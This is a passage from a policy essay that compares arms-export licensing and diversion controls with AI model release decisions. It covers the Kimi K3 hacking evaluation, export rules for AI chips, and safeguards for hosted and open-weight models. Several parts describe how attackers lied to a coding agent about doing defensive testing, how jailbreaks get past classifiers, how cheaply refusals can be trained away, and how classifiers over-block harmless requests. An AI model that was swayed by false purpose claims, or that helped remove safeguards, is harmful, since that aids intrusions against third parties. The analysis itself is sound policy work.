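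Testing safeguards is separate from testing capabilities, since a model may be able to do something dangerous but refuse to. With hosted access, the public uses the model with its refusals and filters in place, so a good test of them is direct evidence about misuse. The same test is much weaker evidence about open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away.

Reassuring results are weaker evidence than alarming ones for all these methods. Getting a model to write a working attack proves that it can, but a tester who fails may have prompted it badly. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help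 "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

Zhang's proposed remedy is threat-actor profiling, in which the developer describes the attacker it is worried about before it designs the test. The profile has six parts:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time

Each part has several levels, drawn where possible from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. A developer might specify a lone novice with a laptop and two weeks, or a criminal group with rented servers and months to prepare, and then choose participants, tools and time limits to match. Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers commit to their analysis before seeing the data. Zhang aims the proposal particularly at open-weight developers.

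This would make test results easier to compare and harder for a developer to reinterpret after a bad score. But a profile describes only what an attacker could do. None of the six parts covers motive or how many such attackers exist.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Governments also run capability tests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a preliminary joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July and updated it on 12 August (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

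One of the two tests was ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and tries to build a working attack from it, earning credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

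The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two strongest models succeeded in six and seven. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, once someone gave it access and told it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

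UK AISI / CAISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms, and contained a route its designers had included for an attacker to find. They also noted that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone and was less certain than their estimates for other models. Ten attempts is also a small sample. With one success, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs, by a standard method, from below 1% to about 45%.

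The evaluators had also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, point out that the comparison is therefore not with those models as the public can use them. This matters for marginal risk because a criminal would be choosing between Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not prevent attacks, and American models with their safeguards on. The assessment did not measure that difference. Kimi K3 could be less capable than the American models and still be more useful to the criminal.

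AISI, the British institute, planned to run its wider set of tests once Kimi K3's weights were public. That order makes sense for research but not for a release decision, because the results would come too late to affect it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot did publish the weights, under a custom licence.

### When the recipient is the public

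An army's record helps predict misuse because the same army will use the next delivery. The public has no comparable record, so the nearest substitute is how people have used earlier models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told the model that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, although few of the intrusions succeeded and people had to check its output for invented results. A case like this is better evidence of likely misuse than a benchmark result, because it involves real attackers and targets.

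Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model was running on its own service. A developer that publishes weights may learn of misuse only from victims or the police, if at all. The record of misuse is therefore likely to be least complete for open-weight releases, where a mistake is hardest to correct.

Intent also has to be assessed differently for a large group. Officials may be unsure whether one army intends to obey the law, but among millions of users it is safe to assume that a few want to break into a hospital's network. The important questions are how many such users there are, what they could do without the model, and how much more they could do with it. Threat-actor profiles help answer the last two questions but not the first.

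Greater capacity indicates lower risk in the User's Guide, where it means an army's ability to control its troops and weapons, but higher risk in Zhang's profiles, where it means an actor's ability to carry out an attack. A developer that borrowed the European checklist without noticing this difference would rate more dangerous actors as safer.

### From a capability score to likely harm

A capability score is evidence for only one step in the argument that misuse is likely. For Kimi K3 to cause a serious intrusion, someone has to want one, obtain initial access to a network, direct the model at it, and avoid or outlast the defenders. The assessment covers what the model does once it has access to an undefended network. Woodward and Rogoyski add that known AI-assisted campaigns mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, so the likely harm depends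 on the victims' security as well as the model.

Low success rates are less reassuring than they look, because attackers can try again. If each attempt on a similar undefended network had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 networks would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Attempts are also cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate from March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated company attack cost about £65. Real defenders would lower the odds, but the test did not measure by how much.

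Suppose an official applied the British standard to the Kimi K3 release anyway. The model can attack weak networks, its safeguards do not prevent this, and attackers have already used AI for this purpose. This evidence arguably establishes a concrete, evidence-based risk that somebody might commit one serious crime with the model. But the same reasoning would apply to many capable models and to much ordinary security software. The "clear risk" test distinguishes between armies reasonably well because some obey the law and others do not. When the recipient is the whole public, there would nearly always be a clear risk, so a useful standard for open release has to include the expected scale of the harm and how much of it the release would add.

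The 2019 ruling is easier to apply to AI releases. A company that relies on its filters to justify a new release is in much the same position as a minister who relied on Saudi assurances. The company should first have to determine how often people misused its previous model despite the filters. For hosted models, it has many of the records it needs to attempt this.

The British treatment of missing evidence is a poor model for AI release decisions. British officials could not make Saudi commanders explain their strikes, so they had some reason not to count every gap in the evidence against the buyer. An AI developer can usually run a missing test itself or let someone else run it. If missing tests favoured release, the developer that tested least would find it easiest to publish its model. A missing test that the developer could have run should therefore count against release.

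## Diversion to users nobody approved

An army that obeys the law can still lose its weapons to people who don't. British officials who trust the buyer of the 200 sights therefore also have to predict what storekeepers, shipping agents and friendly militias will do, though they may know little about them. Diversion includes both an officer selling a sight to a smuggler and the army lending one to a militia.

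### What Article 11 requires

Article 11 of *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) obliges every member involved in a transfer to take measures against diversion. The exporting state must assess the risk and consider ways to lower it. It may examine the parties to the deal, demand more documents or assurances, or refuse the licence. The Arms Trade Treaty's *Possible Measures to Prevent and Address Diversion*, a paper for members, gives a longer list of measures, and each state can choose those that are useful and within its means.

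Refusal is only one of these options. Article 11 sets no threshold at which a state must refuse an export, unlike Article 7, which requires refusal once the state finds an overriding risk of certain harms. An exporter that expects its rifles to reach a terrorist group must still consider that risk under Article 7, which covers arms that "could be used" by anyone for terrorist offences. If officials expect the rifles to be diverted but cannot guess what the buyers plan to do with them, the treaty lets the officials decide whether to export.

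Article 11 also covers fewer goods than Articles 6 and 7. It applies to the treaty's eight categories of weapon but not to ammunition or parts.

A member that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures", which may include warning other states, examining the diverted shipment and prosecuting those responsible. Project Ploughshares' *The risk of diversion in the arms transfer cycle* observes that governments tend to discuss how to prevent diversion and neglect how to respond to it. Diversion is also hard to detect, and the first sign of it may be a weapon on a battlefield.

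### Four routes out of the approved chain

Much of the best evidence on diversion comes from tracing weapons recovered in conflicts. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) analyses more than 40,000 items that local forces recovered from Islamic State in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2017. The organisation's investigators recorded serial and lot numbers at the front, then asked manufacturers and governments where each item had gone.

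Some diversions begin when a broker forges an end-user certificate, or gets a genuine one from a corrupt official, and the exporting state licenses a sale to a customer who will never receive the goods. Licensing officials can sometimes catch this before shipment by asking the supposed customer to confirm the order.

In an unauthorised re-export, a genuine customer receives the goods, then passes them on without the exporter's permission. Conflict Armament Research found that such re-exports were a significant source of Islamic State's weapons and ammunition. The United States and Saudi Arabia had bought most of the re-exported material from Eastern European members of the European Union, apparently for Syrian opposition forces.

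Weapons also disappear from government stockpiles, sometimes long after the sale. In June 2016 Iraqi forces intercepted an Islamic State convoy near Fallujah that was carrying heavy machine-gun ammunition. According to the markings, a Belgian company had made it in 1982 under a contract with Libya. A Belgian official assessing that contract could not have foreseen where the ammunition would be 34 years later.

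The last route is capture, as when Islamic State seized large quantities of weapons from Iraqi forces in 2014. But Conflict Armament Research argues that foreign supplies to Syria's factions gave the group far more than it could have captured otherwise. The age of the material supports this. Fewer than 2% of the group's weapons dated from 2010 or later, compared with more than 15% of its ammunition, and most of that newer ammunition was made after the Syrian war began. Article 11 leaves out ammunition, which is a serious weakness because an armed group has to keep replacing the ammunition it fires, while a rifle lasts for decades.

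### End-use assurances and checks after delivery

Exporters usually guard against re-export by having the buyer promise not to do it. When Bulgaria licensed anti-armour rockets for Saudi Arabia in 2014, the Saudi defence ministry certified that they were for its land forces and promised not to re-export, lend or rent them without Bulgaria's written permission. Bulgaria shipped the rockets that December. Iraqi police recovered one from Islamic State during the battle for Ramadi, which ended in February 2016, and others from the same lot turned up in Fallujah, Tal Afar and Mosul.

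Whether a re-export breaches the buyer's promise depends on how the promise is worded. In 2002 and 2003, Romania licensed some sales to an American company on the basis of international import certificates, which do not forbid the buyer to pass the goods on. Rockets from those sales also reached Islamic State, but their re-export is harder to call a breach. Conflict Armament Research concludes that such certificates do not effectively deter diversion.

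An exporter can also check what happens after shipment. The simplest check is a delivery verification certificate, which confirms that the goods arrived, but some exporters also send inspectors. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks private American sales, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the US government supplies. Inspectors can compare the serial numbers in a storeroom with those on the delivery record. Comparing serial numbers works best for durable items that stay in one place, since inspectors cannot count ammunition that soldiers say they have fired.

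Finding a breach does not bring the weapon back, and because the buyer is usually a sovereign government, the exporter's main sanction is to refuse the next licence. European Union rules require member states to consider such breaches but, as with other evidence of diversion risk, do not require them to refuse a licence.

### An anti-tank missile in Ramadi

The fastest diversion that Conflict Armament Research documented began on 12 December 2015, when Bulgaria exported an anti-tank guided missile to the US Army. The sale went through Kiesler Police Supply, an Indiana company that advertises equipment for American police. The Army had supplied an original end-user certificate naming the United States as the end user. The Bulgarian file also contained a delivery verification certificate.

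Iraqi Federal Police recovered the missile's launch tube from Islamic State forces during the battle for Ramadi, which ended on 9 February 2016. An investigator recorded the tube's markings nine days later. The missile had therefore passed from Bulgaria to the US Army and then to Islamic State in Iraq in at most 59 days.

Conflict Armament Research inferred that the Ramadi tube had travelled through Syria. In December 2016 the Syrian opposition group Jaysh al-Nasr published photographs of its fighters using a missile of the same type and lot, with serial number 365 (the Ramadi tube was number 286). Investigators had also seen no similar weapons in Iraqi government stocks. BuzzFeed News' *Blowback* reported that the real customer appeared to be the CIA, which was secretly arming Syrian rebels.

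Nobody has established how Islamic State got the missile from the rebels. The photographs appeared ten months after the battle, so they do not show that Jaysh al-Nasr lost this missile. Islamic State may have captured it, as it did some Romanian rockets that had also gone to the US Army. In June 2016 the group captured a crate of those rockets from rebels whom the United States had armed and trained, and Iraqi forces found rockets from the same lot in an Islamic State convoy that month.

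The United States did not answer the investigators' request to trace the missile, and Kiesler declined to comment. A Defense Department spokesman did not dispute that Islamic State had obtained American-supplied weapons, according to NDTV. He said verified diversion could lead to "possible curtailment of support".

Every document in this case seems to have been genuine, and Bulgarian officials confirmed that the United States had promised not to pass on weapons bought under such agreements. Verifying the buyer's identity would therefore not have helped, and neither would proof of delivery, since the missile probably did reach the Army first. The mismatch between the product and the customer was a better warning. The missile was a Soviet design, and the Army has an office that buys such "non-standard" ammunition for partner forces, so a Bulgarian official could reasonably have asked why the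 Army wanted the missile for itself.

The Ramadi case is good evidence that a respectable buyer and complete paperwork are not enough to prevent diversion. It does not show that most American purchases end up with terrorists. This kind of tracing cannot establish how common diversion is, because investigators see only what someone recovers.

### AI chips and the November 2026 rule

AI chips are diverted in some of the same ways as weapons. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips to China, and smugglers have hidden where shipments were going. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Department of Justice case against a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

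A Chinese company can also rent chips in a third country. An inspector would find all the chips still at the data centre that bought them, even though a customer the US government would not have approved is using them.

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule to deal with this. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

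"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across several sites.

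The rule can also require a licence after the sale if a data centre begins to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, even if the current owner of the chips had no part in the original export. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS cited diversion risks when it added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The requirements excluded qualifying customers with American headquarters or parent companies. Controls on whole countries are easier to administer than investigations of individual buyers, but they also burden honest companies. The remote-access control depends on what the supplier knows, so a customer may evade it by hiding its parent company behind a subsidiary elsewhere.

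### How an AI model reaches unapproved users

The theft of weapons has the most obvious counterpart in AI, which is the theft of a model's weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the provider's filters or account checks, and the provider can't withdraw access. An army can discover a theft by counting its weapons, but a developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights. Vetting customers offers little protection, since the thief may never have been one. The relevant evidence is how well the developer and any partner holding a copy secure their computers.

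An approved customer who sells or lends account access to others resembles an arms buyer who re-exports without authorisation. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that export rules assume known parties, whereas a model may be answering anonymous users. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government cited diversion risks and required licences before foreigners could use two Anthropic models. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) recounts that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time.

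Bulgaria could not disable its missiles after exporting them, but a provider of hosted access can look for activity that does not fit the approved customer and close the account. However, one university account may legitimately serve hundreds of researchers, which can look much like resale to the provider.

Lying to an AI model about the purpose of a task is equivalent to using false papers to obtain arms. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers told the company's coding agent that it was doing defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent searched for weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, while people intervened at only a few decision points. The attackers' other tools were unsophisticated and largely free to download, so the model was probably the hardest part of the operation to replace.

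The campaign was also misuse, since the attackers were using a commercially available product. It belongs in this section because they got the model's help by lying about what it was for. They claimed to be doing defensive testing, which was plausible because that is a common reason to ask a model for help with hacking. An arms exporter would at least have a signed certificate and could telephone the ministry named on it. The attackers made their claim to the model, which could not contact the owners of the targeted networks.

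Providers could borrow a remedy from arms licensing by asking a customer who wants help with serious security testing to name the organisation it works for and produce that organisation's consent, which the provider's staff would confirm independently. This would be slow for millions of ordinary users but reasonable for a few thousand professionals who want a model with fewer restrictions. It would not stop a real security company from misusing its permission, just as Bulgaria's paperwork did not stop the Army.

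Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, has no close match in arms diversion. Taking apart a purchased weapon to copy its design is somewhat similar. The developer takes no files from the provider and may be a customer with a valid account and a plausible business. A distilled model is usually an imperfect copy, but it may lack the original's safeguards, and its maker can publish it. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones.

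End-use checks for AI could therefore expose some false claims and make resale harder, but they would do almost nothing against theft. They might also catch a customer who buys answers in bulk to train a competitor, but only if someone compares how much the customer uses the model with the stated purpose.

### Why open weights leave no end user to check

Diversion requires an approved user from whom the item can pass to someone else. When a company publishes a model's weights, it permits almost everyone to have them without approving particular users, so a download by a criminal group is not diversion.

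Checking each person who downloads the weights would not solve this. A Just Security article on software exports argues that mandatory customer checks would destroy "the core of open access". They would also be easy to defeat, because the first approved person could pass on a perfect copy. For an open-weight release, the assessor should assume that every group able to run the model will have it, rather than estimate the likelihood of diversion. The assessor then only has to consider how those groups could misuse it.

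A January 2025 American rule controlled the export of certain closed model weights but excluded published ones, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. The distinction has some logic, since a licensing requirement can keep closed weights from a foreign buyer but cannot make published weights private again. However, it also let a developer avoid the control by publishing the weights. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule formally removed the earlier rule's classification for model weights.

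Khawam agrees that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that many users must go through and that a government can regulate. The controls would apply to the other things people need to use the weights, rather than to the copied file. How much control this leaves depends on the model's size.

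Computing power is one possible chokepoint. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that British and American evaluators tested in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Even if a user compressed each parameter to half a byte, the weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so holding them would take at least 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A criminal group would probably rent this hardware, so a cloud company could check who was renting it and why.

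The November rule would not provide that check. Its threshold is about 40 times the hardware needed for one copy of Kimi K3, and it concerns companies headquartered in particular countries. Those criteria are reasonable for a rule meant to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power, but the rule would do little about a small gang elsewhere.

Gomes proposes building controls into chips, which would produce verifiable records of what they were running and limit large jobs that lacked such a record. Gomes acknowledges that older chips, the scale of the task and civil liberties would be obstacles. Smaller models present a further difficulty, because there is no data centre to regulate when a model runs on a personal device. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some already run this way.

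Websites that distribute models are another possible chokepoint. Hugging Face, the best-known, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of which users had adapted from earlier ones. Removing a dangerous model from a site can make it harder for casual users to find, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. Removal would slow the model's spread without reversing it, so the strongest control is still the decision whether to publish.

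### Does restriction push users elsewhere?

Critics of restriction reply that people who lose access to one model will turn to another, often under less supervision. Gomes, who makes this argument most fully, expects that where governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, some users will turn to informal channels and others to providers outside Western regulation. Their activity would then be harder to audit. Countries that cannot afford to train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

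Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that shutting down American open-weight models would redirect users to Chinese ones. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day shutdown of the two Anthropic models under the June 2026 restrictions helped Chinese developers who offered cheaper open-weight alternatives. Such a shift could last. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes a Chinese strategy of giving models away and selling the services around them, and a company that has rebuilt its software around those services may not switch back when the American model returns.

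Gomes cites the smuggled Nvidia chips and a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These are good evidence that people evade restrictions, but they don't establish how much activity a restriction displaces or whether total harm goes up. Smugglers may obtain fewer chips than they would have bought legally, and an employee using a forbidden chatbot to edit a report is a poor guide to what a terrorist would do.

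Ordinary users who switch models pose a different risk from dangerous ones. If a hospital moves from a monitored American service to a Chinese model on its own computers, the American provider loses a customer and some ability to detect abuse, but the hospital was unlikely to attack anyone. If a criminal group makes the same move, the risk depends largely on how much less capable its new model is. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

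On that estimate, keeping a new model closed would delay an attacker's access to similar abilities by several months. That could help if software companies used the time to find and repair flaws, although Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The estimate covers only hacking, and the delay could be longer or shorter for biological weapons. It also assumes that other developers keep publishing their models. A company that publishes a model well ahead of every other open one is the one removing the delay, so it cannot defend the release by arguing that users would have gone elsewhere.

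The displacement objection is strongest against sudden bans that leave legitimate users with nothing comparable. Gomes accepts that restrictions can keep more users in supervised systems if they come with an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. Some people would still leave, particularly those who wanted to avoid supervision, but honest users would have less reason to. The objection is weaker against safety requirements that leave a model available. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that developers of these models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

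## Conditions, safeguards and withdrawal

Officials who find a risk in the sale of the 200 weapon sights can try to reduce it before deciding whether to refuse the sale. Article 7(2) of the Arms Trade Treaty obliges the exporting state to consider whether any measures could reduce the risk, such as confidence-building measures or programmes developed jointly with the importing state. The exporting state then decides based on the remaining risk.

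An exporter only has to consider mitigation and may conclude that nothing suitable is available. But if officials expect a training course to make the army more careful, they may approve a sale they would otherwise have refused, and civilians will suffer if the course fails. Mitigation does not apply under Article 6, whose prohibitions are absolute.

### What states count as mitigation

The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation found that governments use the word for different things. Some delegations counted parts of their own assessment, such as consulting embassies and intelligence services, while others counted the exporting company's internal checks. These steps may improve the decision, but they do not change what the army does with the sights.

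Other measures apply to the buyer. An exporter can write limits on use or re-export into the end-use assurance, train the buyer's soldiers in humanitarian law, help the army keep better records of its weapons, or reserve the right to inspect them. It can also deliver in batches. If Britain shipped 50 sights at a time, it could stop after the first report that soldiers had used them to raid a village, though the army would keep the sights it already had.

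In their official reports on the treaty, governments mostly described measures against diversion. The working group quotes 2019 research by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which found that a few states write explicit bans on certain violations of humanitarian and human rights law into end-user certificates. Beyond these bans, states rarely use legal training, reform of the buyer's security forces or other measures aimed directly at the harms in Article 7, because they lack the resources.

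There is little evidence that measures against misuse work. During the treaty negotiations, some participants pointed out that training rarely has a visible effect until long after the exporter issues the licence, and that the effect may not last. The army could have all 200 sights before its officers attend a single class. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that training can help, but only if it is timely and reliable and both governments are able and willing to carry it out properly. These are expert judgements, and the effect of training would be difficult to measure because nobody can observe how the same army would have behaved without it.

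Participants in the working group recognised that an exporter decides on one day while many of these measures take years. They said exporters should therefore monitor the results and remain able to react, although the treaty does not require this.

### Reassessment after approval

Under Article 7(7), an exporting state that "becomes aware of new relevant information" after granting a licence is "encouraged to reassess the authorization", consulting the importing state if appropriate. The article does not require the exporting state to look for such information, set a deadline, or specify what to do if the risk has grown. The European Union added a nearly identical sentence to its Common Position. Dutch courts spent almost two years on a case whose outcome depended partly on whether this encouragement obliges a government to act.

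### The Dutch dispute over F-35 parts

The Netherlands takes part in the American-led F-35 fighter programme, and a warehouse at Woensdrecht holds American spare parts for several countries' aircraft. In 2016 the Dutch trade minister issued a general licence with no end date that let the warehouse supply Israel and other countries without a separate licence for each delivery. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel responded in Gaza, the minister reassessed the licence and allowed deliveries to continue.

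Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum went to court to stop the Netherlands from exporting F-35 parts to Israel. They lost in December 2023 but won on appeal on 12 February 2024, when the Hague Court of Appeal found a clear risk that Israel might use F-35s in serious violations of humanitarian law. According to JURIST's *Netherlands appeals court orders stop to the export of fighter jet parts* (2024), the judges thought Israel took too little account of what its attacks did to civilians. The court gave the government seven days to stop the exports.

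The minister amended the licence to exclude Israel but also appealed the judgment. The government mainly argued that foreign policy is for the state to determine (Government of the Netherlands, *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts*, 2024). TRT World reports that government lawyers also argued that Israel could easily find the parts elsewhere.

The appeal court had left room for a conditional licence, which the trade minister described in an April 2024 letter to parliament, part of the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2024), the Dutch lower house's papers on arms export policy. The government could in principle license the parts again if Israel was at war with other states or armed groups in the region and kept its F-35s out of operations in Gaza. The government believed that Iran's attack on Israel on 13 April had created such a situation, and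 it was discussing the Gaza condition with Israeli officials, but the ban stayed in place. The condition would have been hard to check, since the same aircraft could fly against Iran one week and over Gaza the next, and Dutch officials would probably have had to rely on Israel's own account of the flights.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) overturned the appeal ruling on 3 October 2025. It held that a minister may reassess a licence when circumstances change but does not have to. A minister who does reassess it must apply the mandatory criteria and stop the exports if there is a clear risk. The appeal judges had found that the minister did not apply that test in 2023, and had then applied it themselves. The Supreme Court ruled that they should have sent the decision back to the minister, because courts must show great restraint in matters of security and foreign policy. It gave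 the minister six weeks to reassess the licence, and the export ban remained in force in the meantime.

The court's independent legal adviser had disagreed, concluding that the treaty, the Common Position and the Geneva Conventions do require a reassessment when new information points to a clear risk (Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders, 2025, *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*). *A Judicial Compromise* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that interpreting the rules by their purpose, the approach the European Court of Justice typically prefers, could have led to a partly different outcome.

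The Supreme Court's reading fits the word "encouraged" better, but it gives governments a reason not to reassess licences. A government can let exports continue under an existing licence, but must apply the clear-risk test if it reopens that licence. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer (2025) that they could not consider wider foreign-policy interests in such a reassessment. A government that cares about those interests therefore has a further reason not to begin one.

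When the Dutch government completed its reassessment on 13 November, a ceasefire had been in place in Gaza for a month. Ministers wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025) that this was too short a time to judge whether the ceasefire would last. They kept Israel excluded from the licence and promised another review within six months. PAX's *Crucial victory* presents the decision as recognition that a clear risk remained, but the ministers' letter contains no such finding. Outsiders cannot check whether the assessment itself does, because the ministers refused to publish it, saying in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister en de Staatssecretaris* (2025) that it contained information that could harm relations with other countries. They reassessed the licence again in mid-May 2026, kept the exclusion and planned another review within six months,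 according to the Dutch government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026).

British ministers had also faced incomplete evidence over Yemen but continued to grant licences, whereas Dutch ministers, unsure about the ceasefire, continued to refuse them. This difference probably arose largely because each government left existing arrangements in place. A court had already stopped the Dutch exports, and ministers treated uncertainty as a reason not to resume them.

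A government can revoke a licence without a court order. In 2025 Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer that they had revoked licences for goods used in Israeli naval ships after a reassessment found a growing risk. They did so without any concrete sign that the ships were taking part in the fighting in Gaza.

Withdrawing the F-35 licence stopped future direct deliveries to Israel, but the Dutch government could not recover the parts that Israel already had. PAX reports that no Dutch F-35 parts have gone directly to Israel since 12 February 2024. Dutch companies still send parts to the United States and other partners, who may build them into aircraft for any member of the programme. Dutch officials assess the partner country as the recipient, because the final user is unknown at the time of export. The trade minister wrote in April 2024 that Dutch-made parts were unlikely to be reaching Israeli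 F-35s, but based this on confidential data. Stopping exports to partners as well would have disrupted the wider programme, since some Dutch companies are the only suppliers of a component for about 1,000 aircraft worldwide.

### AI safeguards before and after publication

A company that provides hosted access can withdraw a model more completely than the Dutch government could withdraw its parts, because the customer never holds a copy. A company that has published the weights cannot even stop new copies from being distributed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that a developer that publishes the weights gives up every control it would otherwise have after release.

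| Safeguard | Under hosted access | After publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking classifier | A smaller AI system screens requests and answers | Users can run the model without it |
| Account monitoring | The provider looks for misuse and closes accounts | The developer has no accounts to monitor |
| Vetted access | The provider admits only approved customers | Anyone can get a copy |
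| Repair and withdrawal | The provider corrects faults or switches the model off | Existing copies stay as they are |
| Trained refusals | The model declines dangerous requests | Users can train the refusals away |
| Removal of dangerous training material | The model lacks some of what an attacker needs | The gap remains until someone fills it by further training |

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so every downloaded copy has them at first, but they can be removed. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200, and others who needed only about 100 training examples to undo a model's safety training. Researchers have also removed a closed model's protections through its provider's customisation service, but in that case the provider can notice what a customer is doing and cut off access.

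Safeguards that users can remove may still prevent accidents. A hospital that runs an open-weight model, for example, will probably keep any filter the developer supplies. An attacker will not, so the filter should not lower the estimated risk of deliberate misuse. The developer's safety tests also become less informative over time, because they apply to the version it released and not to the many versions other people make from it.

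### How a classifier over-blocks

Blocking classifiers are among the most important safeguards for hosted models, but setting them to miss fewer attacks frustrates more users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers that screen hacking requests to the company's public model, Claude Fable 5, block clearly harmful requests, such as those to build a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as those to find security flaws, which both defenders and attackers make. Anthropic adds a "safety margin" by also blocking some requests that are probably harmless.

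The margin allows for two kinds of failure. A classifier sometimes misjudges a dangerous request, and a stricter setting makes this less likely. Users also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks are only slightly effective, so with a wide margin the requests they get through are often ones the classifier did not need to block. The margin protects much less against a universal jailbreak, which opens up a whole range of harmful behaviour.

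A stricter classifier stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90 of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 harmless requests. The provider then makes the classifier stricter, so that it catches 99 harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the others, or about 10,000. The change stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. It may be worthwhile if one of the nine would have led to a hospital being shut down, but may not be if all nine users could have found the answer with a search engine.

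Blocking harmless requests mostly affects programmers and security staff, because their ordinary work looks most like an attack. Anthropic made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than at any earlier launch and expected it to annoy users. In June 2026 it added another classifier, which flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic reduces the inconvenience by passing blocked requests to an older model, but it gives no figure for how many harmless requests Fable 5 blocks.

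Over-blocking can also make people less safe if it stops a defender from getting help to find a flaw before an attacker does. Anthropic responds by giving selected, vetted partners a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5, for defensive work. A small, unvetted company still has to use the stricter version.

### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a more durable safeguard for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training so that the model would learn less about hacking.

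Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skills, so a developer probably cannot remove much of a model's hacking ability without making it worse at the work most customers want. Removal may work better for biological weapons, if the dangerous knowledge is rarer and easier to separate from the rest.

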